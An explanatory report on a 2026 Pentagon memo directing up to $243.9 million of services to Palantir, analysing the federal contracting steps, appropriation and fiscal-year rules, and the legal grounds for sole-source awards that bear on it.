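# The August 2026 Pentagon memo directing up to $243.9 million to Palantir

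## Palantir, the Pentagon's purchasing offices and the steps of a purchase

On 4 August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the US deputy secretary of defense, issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". In it he directed two senior officials to fund up to $243.9 million of services from Palantir Technologies, an American software company, through 31 March 2027. Reporters saw the memo the following week. Feinberg did not name a contract in it. According to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026), he also did not cite any of the reasons for which federal rules allow an agency to buy without competition.

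President Trump rebranded Feinberg's department the Department of War in 2025, and Feinberg used that name in the memo. Changing the legal name requires an act of Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). Congress has not passed one, so the department is still legally the Defense Department. It is usually called "the Pentagon" for short, after its headquarters building.

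### What Palantir sells

Large organizations tend to keep their records in systems that do not work together. An army may keep spare parts in one database, repair schedules in another and supplier contracts in a third, each with its own codes for the same truck. Palantir's software connects to all three and links each record to the thing it describes, so an analyst who looks up the truck can see which part is missing, which supplier is late and which repair crew is idle. Staff can then act from the same screen, such as by moving a part between bases. The company calls this mapping of records to real things the "Ontology".

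Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, describes four main products. Foundry is the general data platform that all of Palantir's commercial customers and many of its government customers use. Military and intelligence users combine data from sensors and other sources in Gotham to follow events and plan missions. The Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, connects other companies' large language models to a customer's own data. Apollo installs and updates the other three products wherever the customer runs them. Palantir stresses that it does not collect or sell data, and that its customers bring data they already have access to.

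Palantir was founded in 2003 and first made software to help American intelligence agencies hunt terrorists. Its best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system that grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship artificial intelligence project. DefenseScoop also lists Warp Speed, for running factories, and ShipOS, for modernizing shipbuilding, among its products. In his memo, Feinberg praised the company's work on delays in munitions production. That sounds closer to the factory software than to Maven, but he did not name a product.

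### How much of its business is with the US government

Palantir took in $4.5 billion in 2025 from 954 customers, and 54% of that came from governments, including foreign ones. US government contracts alone supplied about 42% of the total, The Information reported, based on the company's disclosures.

The business has grown very fast since. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports revenue of $2.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, almost double that of a year earlier. The US government accounted for $953 million, or about 41%, so its share has hardly changed. Sales to American companies grew faster still, to $984 million, and exceeded sales to the US government for the first time. Gerut puts the company's market value at $430 billion.

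The sum in the memo is modest compared with these figures. Spread evenly over the nearly eight months it covers, $243.9 million is about $31 million a month, roughly a tenth of what Palantir was earning from the US government each month in the third quarter. The full sum is under 3% of the roughly $8.53 billion in revenue the company expects for 2026. Some of it may not be new business, because it could pay for work the department would have continued anyway.

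The memo's maximum of $243.9 million equals about a third of the Defense Department's commitments to Palantir in fiscal year 2025, which the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence in government, puts at $716 million. The group also counted nearly $1 billion in commitments for the part of fiscal 2026 it had covered. (The federal fiscal year runs from October to September.)

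### Who can do what

The deputy secretary is the department's second-ranking official and in practice runs much of its daily business. He can set priorities, give orders to the officials below him and settle their disputes over the budget. He cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated (set aside by law), and his orders do not remove the legal conditions on a purchase. He does not ordinarily sign contracts.

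Feinberg addressed the memo's instruction to two officials who report to him, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the comptroller. The under secretary is in charge of policy on buying equipment and services and on keeping equipment in working order. He or she oversees the large purchasing programs and can push a program office to act, but cannot freely use the money in other offices' accounts. The comptroller is the department's chief financial officer, who prepares the budget request and releases appropriated money to the offices that will spend it. The comptroller can look for unspent funds and move them within limits that Congress sets, but cannot move them to a purpose Congress has not authorized and does not choose suppliers.

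The three military departments hold much of the money: the Army, the Navy (which includes the Marine Corps) and the Air Force (which includes the Space Force). Each has its own appropriations, program offices that work out what to buy, and contracting staff. They take orders from the Pentagon's leadership but must still spend each appropriation on what Congress provided it for. Feinberg told his two officials to work with them on funding options for after March 2027.

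The contracting officer, the last and most junior person in the chain, signs the contract. This is a civil servant or a member of the armed forces who holds a written warrant to bind the government to contracts, often up to a stated amount. A promise from anyone without that authority, however senior, does not normally create a contract. Before signing, the officer must ensure that the purchase meets every legal requirement, and may refuse if it does not. If there will be no competition, the officer must also justify this in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete, as The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* notes. How well this check works depends partly on the officer's willingness to refuse a purchase while working for people who answer, a few levels up, to the deputy secretary.

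### An ordinary purchase, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an Army logistics office maintains 9,000 trucks and repeatedly learns too late that parts have not arrived. It wants software that would warn it in time.

The office first writes a requirement, which states what it needs. Here, the software must draw on three existing databases, flag any part more than 30 days late and serve 400 staff. A good requirement describes the job rather than a particular product, because one written around a single company's product can determine who wins before other companies hear of the purchase. The office also makes its own cost estimate of $6 million a year, or $18 million over three years.

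Market research comes next. Contracting staff look at what is on sale, talk to other agencies and publish a request for information. Seven companies reply, and four seem able to do the work. The research also shows whether a finished commercial product would meet the need. If so, that product generally gets preference over a system built from scratch under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. This preference matters to companies like Palantir, which mentions the act in its annual report among its expectations about growth with large customers.

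Next, a budget officer confirms that the logistics office has $6 million for the first year in an account that Congress meant for this kind of expense. Money in many such accounts expires at the end of the fiscal year, although the department may use one year's money for a continuing service that runs up to twelve months into the next. This timing also matters for the Palantir memo, because August 2026 to March 2027 spans two fiscal years.

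This stage is easier for a large, established program. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon planned to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own funding line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Services without such a line must draw on a broader account, where they compete with everything else it funds.

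Once the funds are confirmed, the contracting officer publishes a solicitation, the formal invitation to make offers. It sets out the requirement, the contract terms and the factors the government will use to choose, which here are technical quality, past performance and price, in that order. Any qualified company has 30 days to respond. Competition in the full legal sense means that every responsible supplier may make an offer and that the government judges the offers by criteria it announced beforehand.

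Three companies make offers for the first year, at $4.8 million, $5.4 million and $7.1 million. The Army's reviewers rule out the cheapest product because it cannot draw on one of the three databases. They find the most expensive slightly better than the middle one, but the official who makes the choice decides that the difference is not worth another $1.7 million a year. The official picks the $5.4 million offer and records the reasons in the file. The Army will need that record to defend its reasoning if a losing company brings a bid protest, which is a formal legal challenge.

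At the award, the contracting officer signs a contract with the winner. This contract lets the Army place orders for three years up to a ceiling of $18 million, though the Army hasn't promised to spend that much. The officer signs the first order the same day, which covers 400 users for one year and costs $5.4 million.

That order creates an obligation, a legally binding commitment of appropriated money, and the Army records $5.4 million against its account. The Army can place later orders worth up to another $12.6 million, but it owes none of that amount yet and may never use it.

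Payment comes last. Each month the company bills $450,000, an Army employee confirms that the software is working, and the department's finance service pays. After six months, the company has received $2.7 million. A journalist could then have some justification for describing the deal as worth any of three amounts: $18 million, $5.4 million or $2.7 million.

### Ceilings in Palantir's own accounts

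A contract's ceiling can be much higher than the amount obligated under it, as Palantir's accounts show. At the end of 2025 the company valued its remaining government deals at $4.4 billion, assuming customers would take up every option and cancel nothing. That figure excludes another $12.3 billion of "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contracts, because their funding "has not yet been determined or guaranteed". These work like the invented Army contract, in which the agency agrees the terms and a maximum, then orders as it goes. Palantir's ten-year enterprise agreement with the Army, which dates from July 2025 and has a ceiling of $10 billion, probably accounts for most of the $12.3 billion.

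Even the $4.4 billion is not guaranteed. Many of the contracts let the customer end them "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the company, and the federal government cannot exercise an option more than a year in advance. Readers therefore can't learn much from the headline figure for a Palantir award without looking up the orders placed under it. The "up to" $243.9 million in Feinberg's memo is also a maximum, but it is set in an instruction to officials rather than in a contract award.

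### The same purchase with one supplier

If the logistics office had gone straight to the company that offered $7.1 million, the contract would have been a sole-source award, which is a contract given to one supplier without inviting others to compete. The press calls these awards "no-bid", which is slightly misleading because the chosen company does normally submit an offer.

When buying from a single company without competition, the office still needs a requirement, funds in the right account and market research, which now has to help show why other suppliers can't meet the requirement. The contracting officer writes a justification that cites one of the exceptions in law, and more senior officials must approve it for larger sums. The office then sends the solicitation only to that company, and the evaluation becomes a negotiation.

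Buying this way can make sense if only one product works or the trucks are needed within weeks, because a contest would waste time and produce the same winner. But the Army no longer learns what other companies would charge. It knew from the three offers that a suitable product was on sale for $5.4 million. With a single offer, the negotiator can compare the company's $7.1 million price only with the office's own $6 million estimate and whatever the company has charged other customers.

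## What the memo orders and what it leaves out

In his one-page memo, Feinberg praised Palantir's current work, ordered two officials to fund its services until the end of March 2027, and told them to look for money for the 21 months after that. DefenseScoop's quotations from all three parts are the best guide to the memo's wording.

### The praise

Feinberg wrote that Palantir is providing "valuable support to improve efficiencies with the defense industrial base", meaning the companies that make and repair weapons and their parts. More specifically, he wrote that Palantir's work gives the department and its prime contractors a better understanding of "delays in production and maintenance of critical munitions and delivery vehicles". A prime contractor holds the main contract for a weapon and hires other firms to make components. In weapons work, a delivery vehicle is usually the missile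 or aircraft that carries a warhead to its target, so Feinberg probably meant missiles and the like rather than trucks, though The Next Web shortened the phrase to "munitions and vehicles".

He added that these efforts were "already resulting in process improvements". But a factory can understand its delays better, and even change its procedures, without delivering a missile any sooner. The passages DefenseScoop quoted contain no figure for time or money saved. Anyone judging whether $243.9 million is a fair price would want to know which weapons the work has helped and by how much.

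Feinberg wrote this passage in the present tense, so Palantir was doing the work before 4 August under some existing arrangement. This makes it more likely that at least part of the money would keep a current service running. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, likewise describes the memo as an order to "sustain" funding. But Feinberg wrote "fund", which could equally cover an expansion.

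Feinberg's praise is also only about Palantir. It is a reason to be pleased with the company, but it doesn't show that no other company could do the job. A contracting officer who wanted to skip a competition on that ground would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

### The two orders

The first order is to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027". The officials have little choice about whether to find money, but "up to" gives them considerable discretion over the amount. Funding $100 million of services, for example, would still comply with the order.

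The exact figure of $243.9 million suggests that somebody calculated it, perhaps from a company quotation or the current rate of spending, rather than setting a round allowance. Neither the department nor Palantir has explained the calculation. The end date is easier to understand because 31 March is the midpoint of the federal fiscal year.

Feinberg's second order is much looser. He told the same two officials to work with the military departments to "identify funding options" for April 2027 to December 2028, "as needed". He set no amount, and the officials could arguably comply by giving him a list of accounts that might have money. The phrase "as needed" also leaves open whether the money will be needed at all, and he did not say who would decide.

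The looser order could still cost more. If spending continued at the first order's average of about $31 million a month, another 21 months would cost about $650 million, though Feinberg may have expected the work to shrink or stop. The period also runs into fiscal years 2028 and 2029, for which the department had not yet sent Congress a budget request.

Feinberg gave the first order to the Pentagon's central offices alone and brought in the military departments only for the second. This could plausibly mean that the central offices would pay at first and the Army, Navy and Air Force would then take over the bill. That would be normal for a service that starts at headquarters and proves useful, but Feinberg did not say so.

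### The missing details

Reporters who read the memo noticed several things that Feinberg had left out:

- He did not name a product. He wrote of "services", and DefenseScoop could not get the department to say which ones. Jamison notes that Boeing and L3Harris, two large defense manufacturers, use Palantir's Warp Speed to connect with suppliers and see production data, but Feinberg did not tie the money to it.
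- He did not name a contract or a contract vehicle, which is an existing agreement under which the department could place an order. Outsiders therefore can't look up the prices, or check how much room remains under the agreement's ceiling.
- He did not say where the money would come from. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven and $60 million for a little-known "Virtual Joint Operations Center". Feinberg did not link the $243.9 million to either.
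- He did not give a legal ground for buying from one company without competition, such as urgency or the lack of another capable supplier.

Feinberg had been more specific five months earlier. In a memo of 9 March, which DefenseScoop also obtained, he named the Maven Smart System and ordered that it become a program of record. He wrote that this would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary for deliberate, sustained development". But he could hardly have set up a formal program without naming it. In August he was instructing the under secretary and the comptroller to find money, and they may already have known exactly which services he meant.

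An order to the comptroller need not include the paperwork for a purchase, which the contracting officer produces later, so an omission from the memo is not necessarily a breach of the rules. The Next Web reports that Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Register, a British technology news site, that one might read the memo as a deputy secretary asking subordinates for ideas. He also said that the memo doesn't mention the duty to justify a purchase without competition, which suggests that the officials either don't know of the duty or see no need to restate it.

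Ignorance seems the less likely explanation, since the department's buyers deal with that duty all the time. Williams's more generous reading fits the second order well, because Feinberg asked for options there, but it fits the first less well, because he specified a company, a maximum and an end date.

The memo's omission of the product is harder to excuse than its omission of a legal ground. A contracting officer can add a legal ground later, but no one can judge whether the department needs the product, or whether another company could supply it, without knowing what it is.

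### How the memo became public

The memo stayed out of public view for a week, until The Register reported it on 11 August. Federal News Network also obtained a copy, according to Jamison, who summarized its report for the trade site ExecutiveGov on 13 August. Nick Wakeman of Washington Technology, a trade publication for government contractors, viewed the memo too, and Defense One republished his article. DefenseScoop viewed it on 12 August and got a reply from the department the next day.

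The Register's sourcing is the least clear. The Next Web, which retold its story, attributes the statement that there would be no competition to a source who could not say whether the deal was final. But it also writes that Wakeman "also viewed" the memo, which implies that The Register had seen it, and mentions that the letterhead reads "Deputy Secretary of War". The Register probably had both the memo and a person to explain it.

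At least three newsrooms therefore had the text in front of them, and the accounts agree on the amount, the company and the two periods. The department's official did not dispute any of this. There are some differences in the details:

| Account | Access to the memo | Draft or issued | End of the second period | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Register, as retold by The Next Web | Apparently saw it, and had a source | Draft | End of 2028 | None, according to the source |
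| Federal News Network, as retold by Jamison | Obtained a copy | Draft | December 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Washington Technology, as republished by Defense One | Viewed it | Not described as a draft | 28 December 2028 | "No-bid" in the headline |
| DefenseScoop | Viewed it | Issued on 4 August | 31 December 2028 | Not mentioned |

Whether the memo was a draft matters most, because Feinberg could have changed or dropped a draft without telling anyone outside the department. The evidence suggests that he issued it. DefenseScoop gives a date of issue, and the department's official called the document a "planning directive" and defended it as normal practice. If Feinberg had never sent it, the official could have played the story down by saying so. The first outlets may have received a copy made before he signed it. The Next Web quotes "improve the efficiencies" where DefenseScoop has "improve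 efficiencies", but a typing slip would explain that difference just as well.

The end date of Dec. 28, 2028, in Wakeman's article is almost certainly an error. DefenseScoop puts "December 31, 2028" in quotation marks, and budget periods tend to finish at the end of a month. Wakeman's sentence also has a grammatical slip ("from April 1, 2027, and Dec. 28, 2028"), so nobody seems to have checked it closely.

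Another date in the same article could mislead readers more. Wakeman writes that the memo follows "a July award" of a ten-year, $10 billion Army agreement, which sounds like July 2026. The U.S. Army made that award on 31 July 2025, more than a year before the memo.

### "Without competition" and "find uses"

The text DefenseScoop quoted does not forbid a competition. The phrase "without a competitive process" came from The Register's source, and "no-bid" came from the headline on Wakeman's article. Both are reasonable inferences from an order that names one company and allows no other, but they could be slightly inaccurate. If the department spent the money under a contract that Palantir already held, there might be no new award to compete for, and the right question would be how Palantir got the earlier contract. The fairest description is that Feinberg chose the supplier in the memo and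 did not address competition.

Feinberg told officials to identify "funding options", which means places to get money. The order to fund services until March also did not include an instruction to look for new uses. The subheading on Wakeman's article therefore inaccurately states that the memo "orders agencies to find uses for the company's software". Wakeman's own text is closer, describing options for "more spending on Palantir products".

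The subheading could still prove right in practice. Congress provides money for particular purposes, so an official paying for Palantir's services from an Army maintenance account, for example, must show that the services help with Army maintenance. That would be a bookkeeping exercise if Feinberg's officials already knew which services they were paying for. Otherwise, finding the money would largely mean finding a use for the software. Feinberg's praise for work already under way suggests that they did know, at least for the period to March 2027. The later period is less certain, because the military departments may not want the same services and would have to fit them into their own plans.

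### The department's reply

The department responded through a person who asked to be identified by DefenseScoop only as a "War Department official". "This planning directive is standard practice", the official said, tying it to meetings hosted by Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), the Pentagon program that brings business executives into military purchasing. The official said the department regularly issues similar funding and planning memos "across a wide range of our industry partners" and that the practice is "not exclusive to any single vendor". It is meant to speed up production by connecting industry leaders with the department, the official said.

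This may well be true. A deputy secretary's job includes deciding which office pays for what, and it would be surprising if Feinberg had never put such a decision in writing for another company. An example would have settled the matter, but the official declined to name any other contractors when DefenseScoop asked. The official also did not directly answer when asked what the department intended to buy and from which funds.

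The Register received much the same reply, and Wakeman noted that Federal News Network had also reported it. All three outlets got the statement from the department, so the repetition adds no evidence. The only other memo of this kind that DefenseScoop describes, Feinberg's March order on Maven, also concerned Palantir.

"Planning directive" also understates what Feinberg wrote. The term fits the order to look for options after March 2027, but the order to fund up to $243.9 million before then goes beyond planning, even though other officials still had to carry it out.

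The Next Web suggests the department could release a few of the other memos, which would show whether Feinberg usually names a company and a sum without naming a product. If he does, the Palantir memo would look less like a favor to one company, and the questions about it would apply to many more purchases.

### Palantir and Congress

Palantir did not respond to requests for comment from The Register or DefenseScoop. The company reported its second-quarter results on 3 August, and its shares rose 12% the next day, the date on the memo. The memo did not become public for another week, so investors were presumably reacting to the results.

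No member of Congress appears to have commented publicly on the memo itself, though several letters from around that time are easy to mistake for such a comment. In one, dated 27 July, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pressed Stephen Feinberg about his ties to Cerberus Capital Management, the investment firm he founded, and about contracts for a missile defense program (Warren 2026, *Follow Up Letter from Senator Warren to Stephen Feinberg on Golden Dome*). She asked for answers by 10 August, the day before The Register's report.

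The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026) is dated 4 August, the same day as the memo. The senators asked the department's inspector general to review awards to companies with ties to the Trump family. They could not have been responding to the memo, which the public did not yet know about.

Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, GEO Targeted by Democrats in Call for DoD, DHS Probe* (2025) reports that Warren and Representative Jamie Raskin wrote to the watchdogs of the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security in December 2025, eight months before Feinberg wrote his memo. They were concerned that some companies, Palantir among them, might be getting no-bid contracts because of close ties to senior officials. Their complaint arose from immigration enforcement.

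## An instruction to fund is not a contract

Feinberg's memo is an instruction to provide Palantir with up to $243.9 million, but it does not commit the government to pay the company anything. Coverage of the memo tends to blur the steps between an instruction and a payment, which is easy to do because the same figure could appear at any step.

| Step | Who takes it | What it does | In the memo |
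|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A senior official | Tells subordinates what to do | Yes |
| Appropriation | Congress, by law | Lets an agency spend money for a stated purpose and time | None named |
| Ceiling | Whoever writes the contract or instruction | Limits spending without requiring any | $243.9 million |
| Obligation | A contracting officer, by signing a contract or order | Commits the government to pay for the work | None |
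| Payment | The department's finance service | Sends cash to the supplier | None |

A supplier with a signed order can sue the government if it does the work and the government refuses to pay. The memo, which Feinberg addressed to his own officials, gives Palantir no such claim. A spending ceiling, such as the $10 billion in Palantir's Army agreement, doesn't give it one either.

### Money in the right account

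The Constitution bars the government from drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Defense Primer* (2024). Congress gave the department $839.2 billion for fiscal 2026 in an act that became law on 3 February 2026, according to the CRS report *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). Feinberg's maximum for Palantir is about 0.03% of that, so the department is not short of money in general.

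But Congress splits the total into accounts. Operation and maintenance got $294.4 billion, procurement $167.5 billion, and research and development $145.9 billion. Federal law (31 U.S.C. 1301(a)) lets an agency use each appropriation only for the purposes Congress set for it. Running software the department already has is normally an operation and maintenance expense, while developing new software usually has to be paid for with research and development money. Feinberg wrote only of "services", which suggests operation and maintenance but doesn't establish which account would pay.

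Some of the money comes with further conditions. Congress often gives a program more than the department requested. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 act, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, lawmakers directed the department to award those increases competitively or give them to programs that had won competitive awards before. An official who found spare money in such a program could have trouble spending it on a supplier Feinberg had already picked. The department has good reason to follow the statement, though it isn't a statute, because the same committees write the department's next budget.

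### Moving money to where it is needed

If the right account doesn't have enough money, the department can move money into it, within limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) defines a transfer as a shift between accounts and a reprogramming as a shift within one account, although the department often uses "reprogramming" for both.

To transfer money, the department needs approval from the White House budget office and must stay under a total that Congress sets each year. The money must also go to "higher priority items, based on unforeseen military requirements", according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). It could be hard for the department to show that the need was unforeseen, because Feinberg described work that Palantir was already doing. A sudden need to expand that work might qualify, but continuing it probably wouldn't.

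Larger shifts also need advance approval from the congressional defense committees. For fiscal 2026 the threshold is $15 million into or out of a single budget line, counting all the year's changes to that line together. For procurement and research lines, it is $15 million or 20% of the line, whichever is less. Feinberg's maximum is about 16 times $15 million, so the department would need approval to move the whole sum into one line. It could in theory spread the sum over 17 lines and stay below $15 million in each, but only if it had made no other large changes to those lines and could show that Palantir's services fit the purpose of every one.

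The timing made a large shift of funds even harder. Congress told the department to submit requests for multiple reprogrammings by 30 June 2026, five weeks before the memo. A single request might still have been possible after that, but the simplest source in August would have been money already in a suitable account, because the department could spend it without moving funds.

### Money from the right year

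Congress also limits most appropriations by time. Under 31 U.S.C. 1502(a), an agency may use such an appropriation only for expenses it properly incurs while the money is available. Under the resulting "bona fide needs" rule, an agency may use each year's money only for a real need of that year. For a continuing service, such as maintenance or guarding a building, the need normally arises when the supplier does the work. Palantir's support in November 2026 would ordinarily come out of the budget for fiscal 2027, the year that began on 1 October.

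The exception for continuing services that run into the next fiscal year is in section 3133 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Contracts for periods crossing fiscal years* (2023). It covers contracts of up to a year for "severable" services, meaning services that an agency can divide into periods that are each useful alone. The department's procurement rule, *Contracts crossing fiscal years*, also covers a new order under an existing contract.

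The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applied an earlier version of this law in *Funding of Maintenance Contract Extending Beyond Fiscal Year* (1996). It allowed Kelly Air Force Base to charge two vehicle maintenance contracts to fiscal 1994, provided that the base had properly awarded both that year and neither ran for more than 12 months.

The first period in Feinberg's memo spans two fiscal years, but the department may not need money from both. If the services are severable, a contracting officer could have signed one order in September, with work starting that month, and charged all the work through March 2027 to fiscal 2026 funds. Or the officer could have signed one order ending on 30 September and a second, paid for with fiscal 2027 funds, starting on 1 October.

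The single order would have appealed to the comptroller because one-year money that the department hasn't obligated by 30 September can't be used for new contracts. Feinberg issued his memo 57 days before that deadline. Perhaps he wanted to use the money before it expired, though he didn't mention this.

The later period, from April 2027 to December 2028, is too long for a single order on one-year money. The department would need a series of orders, or money that lasts longer. An agency may sign a longer service contract if the appropriation behind it remains available throughout, as GAO explained in *Severable Services Contracts* (2009). Congress gave the department $152.3 billion of such money in the budget reconciliation law of July 2025, and the department can obligate it until the end of fiscal 2029. But by February 2026 the department had reportedly sent Congress a plan that distributed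 everything left, so either that plan would have to include Palantir's services or the department would have to change it.

### The unfinished 2027 budget

As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year defense appropriation for fiscal 2027. House appropriators released a $1 trillion bill in June (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). The Senate's version was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). The more than $1.5 billion for Maven in the department's 2027 budget is therefore still a request.

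For now, the department is running on a stopgap law that extends current spending through 11 December. The House passed it 370 to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which House appropriators proposed on 8 December, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. The measure contains full-year money only for Congress's own operations, military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Even if it passes, the stopgap would end 12 days before Feinberg's first period does.

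This matters little if the department signed a single order in September, because the money would already be committed. It matters more if the department planned to pay for the winter's work from the 2027 budget. Last year's stopgap barred the department from using new money to start research and development programs. If the same condition applies this year, a service already running would be easier to fund than a new Palantir tool.

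### What the spending rate would be

The full $243.9 million works out at about $1.02 million a day over the 239 days from 4 August 2026 to 31 March 2027. The table extends that rate to the end of 2028 and shows the totals by fiscal year. The figures after March 2027 are only an illustration.

| Dates | Fiscal year | Days | Cost at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August to 30 September 2026 | 2026 | 57 | $58 million |
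| 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027 | 2027 | 182 | $186 million |
| 1 April to 30 September 2027 | 2027 | 183 | $187 million |
| 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028 | 2028 | 366 | $374 million |
| 1 October to 31 December 2028 | 2029 | 92 | $94 million |

Adding the roughly $650 million for the later period brings the total to about $900 million. If the $243.9 million paid only for services from 1 October, the daily rate would be $1.34 million and the later period would cost about $860 million. The later period could cost far less if much of the $243.9 million went on setting up the software, which the department would pay for only once.

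### Did the Pentagon "hand" Palantir $244 million?

The memo does not show that the Pentagon handed Palantir the work, and Feinberg made no promise to the company in it. Defense One's headline nevertheless has the Pentagon handing Palantir "up to $244M in no-bid work", and the article describes "a pledge to pay the company". "Hands" would be fair once contracting officers had signed orders for about that amount, and even then Palantir would have to do the work before it could collect most of the money.

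The Next Web's headline that the memo "tells staff to spend $244m" correctly describes an instruction but leaves out "up to", which appears only further down. Jamison comes closest by writing that the memo directs officials to "allocate up to $244 million". Officials allocate money before anyone signs an order. Any Palantir award since August would count towards the total only if it paid for the services Feinberg had in mind.

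There is a good argument, though, that the legal distinctions understate the practical effect of an instruction from Feinberg, the department's second-ranking official, that names a company and a sum. Either of the officials he instructed could send back a smaller figure or report a legal obstacle, but would then have to explain this to him. The words "up to" may not restrain them much either, because a maximum set by a superior can easily become a target, especially in the last weeks of a fiscal year, when offices try to use money before it expires. Two sources told DefenseScoop that the memo illustrates the government's plans to further speed up its adoption of Palantir's products.

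The contracting officers who should resist an improper purchase may also be overstretched. In their statement on the 2026 budget, congressional negotiators worried that recent cuts to the department's purchasing workforce would hurt its reforms. Their main concern was speed, but an overloaded officer also has less time to question an order from above.

But officials have personal reasons to be careful. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit more money than Congress has provided, or to commit it before Congress provides it, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime. Congress also doesn't always go along with the department's leaders. The Munitions Acceleration Council, which the deputy secretary set up, identified 13 critical munitions, and the department asked for authority to buy all of them under multi-year contracts. Congress granted it for eight and complained, in the Senate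 Appropriations Committee's statement, that the proposal came without an official budget request or enough savings elsewhere to pay for it.

But unlike that plan, buying $243.9 million of software services with money already in the right account would not require a new law. Palantir will therefore probably receive much of the sum, even though the memo does not entitle it to any.

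## The legal grounds for buying without competition

The Defense Department can give Palantir a new contract without inviting other offers only when at least one of seven exceptions applies. Congress listed them in section 3204 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which PolicyRisk's *§3204 Use of Procedures Other Than Competitive Procedures* reproduces in its current form. According to The Next Web, Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight pointed The Register to this section when it asked him about the memo.

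| Ground | When it applies | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Single source | Only one responsible supplier, or a limited number, can meet the need, and no other kind of product or service will do | Justification before award |
| Urgency | The need is so unusual and pressing that the United States would be seriously injured if the agency could not limit the number of suppliers it asks | Justification, which may follow the award |
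| Industrial mobilization and expertise | The agency must keep a supplier available for a national emergency or industrial mobilization, preserve a nonprofit research capability, or hire an expert for a legal dispute | Justification before award |
| International agreement | A treaty, or a foreign government that is paying, rules out competition | A document describing those terms |
| Statute | A law points to a particular source, or the agency wants brand-name goods to resell, for example in military shops | Usually no justification |
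| National security | Revealing the need would compromise national security unless the agency limits the number of suppliers it asks | Justification before award |
| Public interest | The head of the agency decides that this purchase should not go through competition | Signed determination, and notice to Congress 30 days before award |

Two of these grounds look irrelevant. Feinberg did not mention a foreign government paying for the work, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law naming Palantir as the supplier. The other five have to be checked against the work he described, which is helping the department and its main contractors see where munitions production and maintenance are running late.

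### Could another company do it?

Whether only one company can meet the department's need depends heavily on how the department describes that need. Many companies sell software that combines databases and tracks supplies, so more than one could probably provide "software that flags late missile parts". But if the department needs to keep its present Palantir installation running, only Palantir can do that, because nobody else can license its code.

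A contracting officer who describes a need by brand name, or by features peculiar to one manufacturer, is restricting competition and has to justify it. This rule is in the rewritten Part 6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. The department's buyers have worked under the new text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, since 1 February 2026.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6*, the order to contracting staff that put the new Part 6 into force, also requires an officer who relies on the single-source ground to post a public notice asking which companies could do the job. The officer must report the answers in the justification. The head of the buying organization can waive the notice or delegate that power to a general, an admiral or a senior civilian executive.

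Objections from other companies can change an agency's plans. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had intended to give some data analysis work to Thomson Reuters Special Services without competition. Smith (2026), in *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA*, reports that ICE withdrew the plan in August 2026 after feedback from industry. The company still won the work the following month, in a five-year agreement worth $125 million.

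### Continuing work that Palantir already does

The department would probably do better with a special rule for follow-on work, which comes under the single-source ground. It applies when an agency wants the original supplier to continue a "highly specialized" service. The agency may then treat that supplier as the only source, even if others could do the job, provided that a switch would probably have one of two results:

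- The government would pay a substantial amount twice, and would not expect competition to save enough to make up for it.
- The delay would be unacceptable.

Palantir was apparently doing the work before the memo, so it probably counts as the original supplier. A replacement would have to build new links to the department's and its contractors' databases, get security approval and train the users. Trade press reports suggest that manufacturers such as Boeing and L3Harris already share production data through Palantir's software. If so, some of them might have to change their systems too.

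Under Part 6, a justification based on follow-on work should estimate the duplicated cost and explain how the officer arrived at the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a new supplier would cost $60 million to set up and that competition would cut the price of the work by 10%. On $243.9 million of services, the saving would be about $24 million, so the switch would lose money. But if the work continued at the same rate to the end of 2028, for a total of about $900 million, the saving would be about $90 million, which is more than the setup cost. The department's case is therefore much stronger for the period to March 2027 than for the whole period in the memo.

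The argument from delay also gets weaker over time. ICE used it to justify choosing Palantir in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone*. Palantir had promised to deploy a system within ten months, while ICE estimated that its competitors would need 18 to 24. If a rival chosen in August 2026 needed that long to build a munitions tracker, it would finish between February and August 2028, far too late for Feinberg's first period but before the end of his second.

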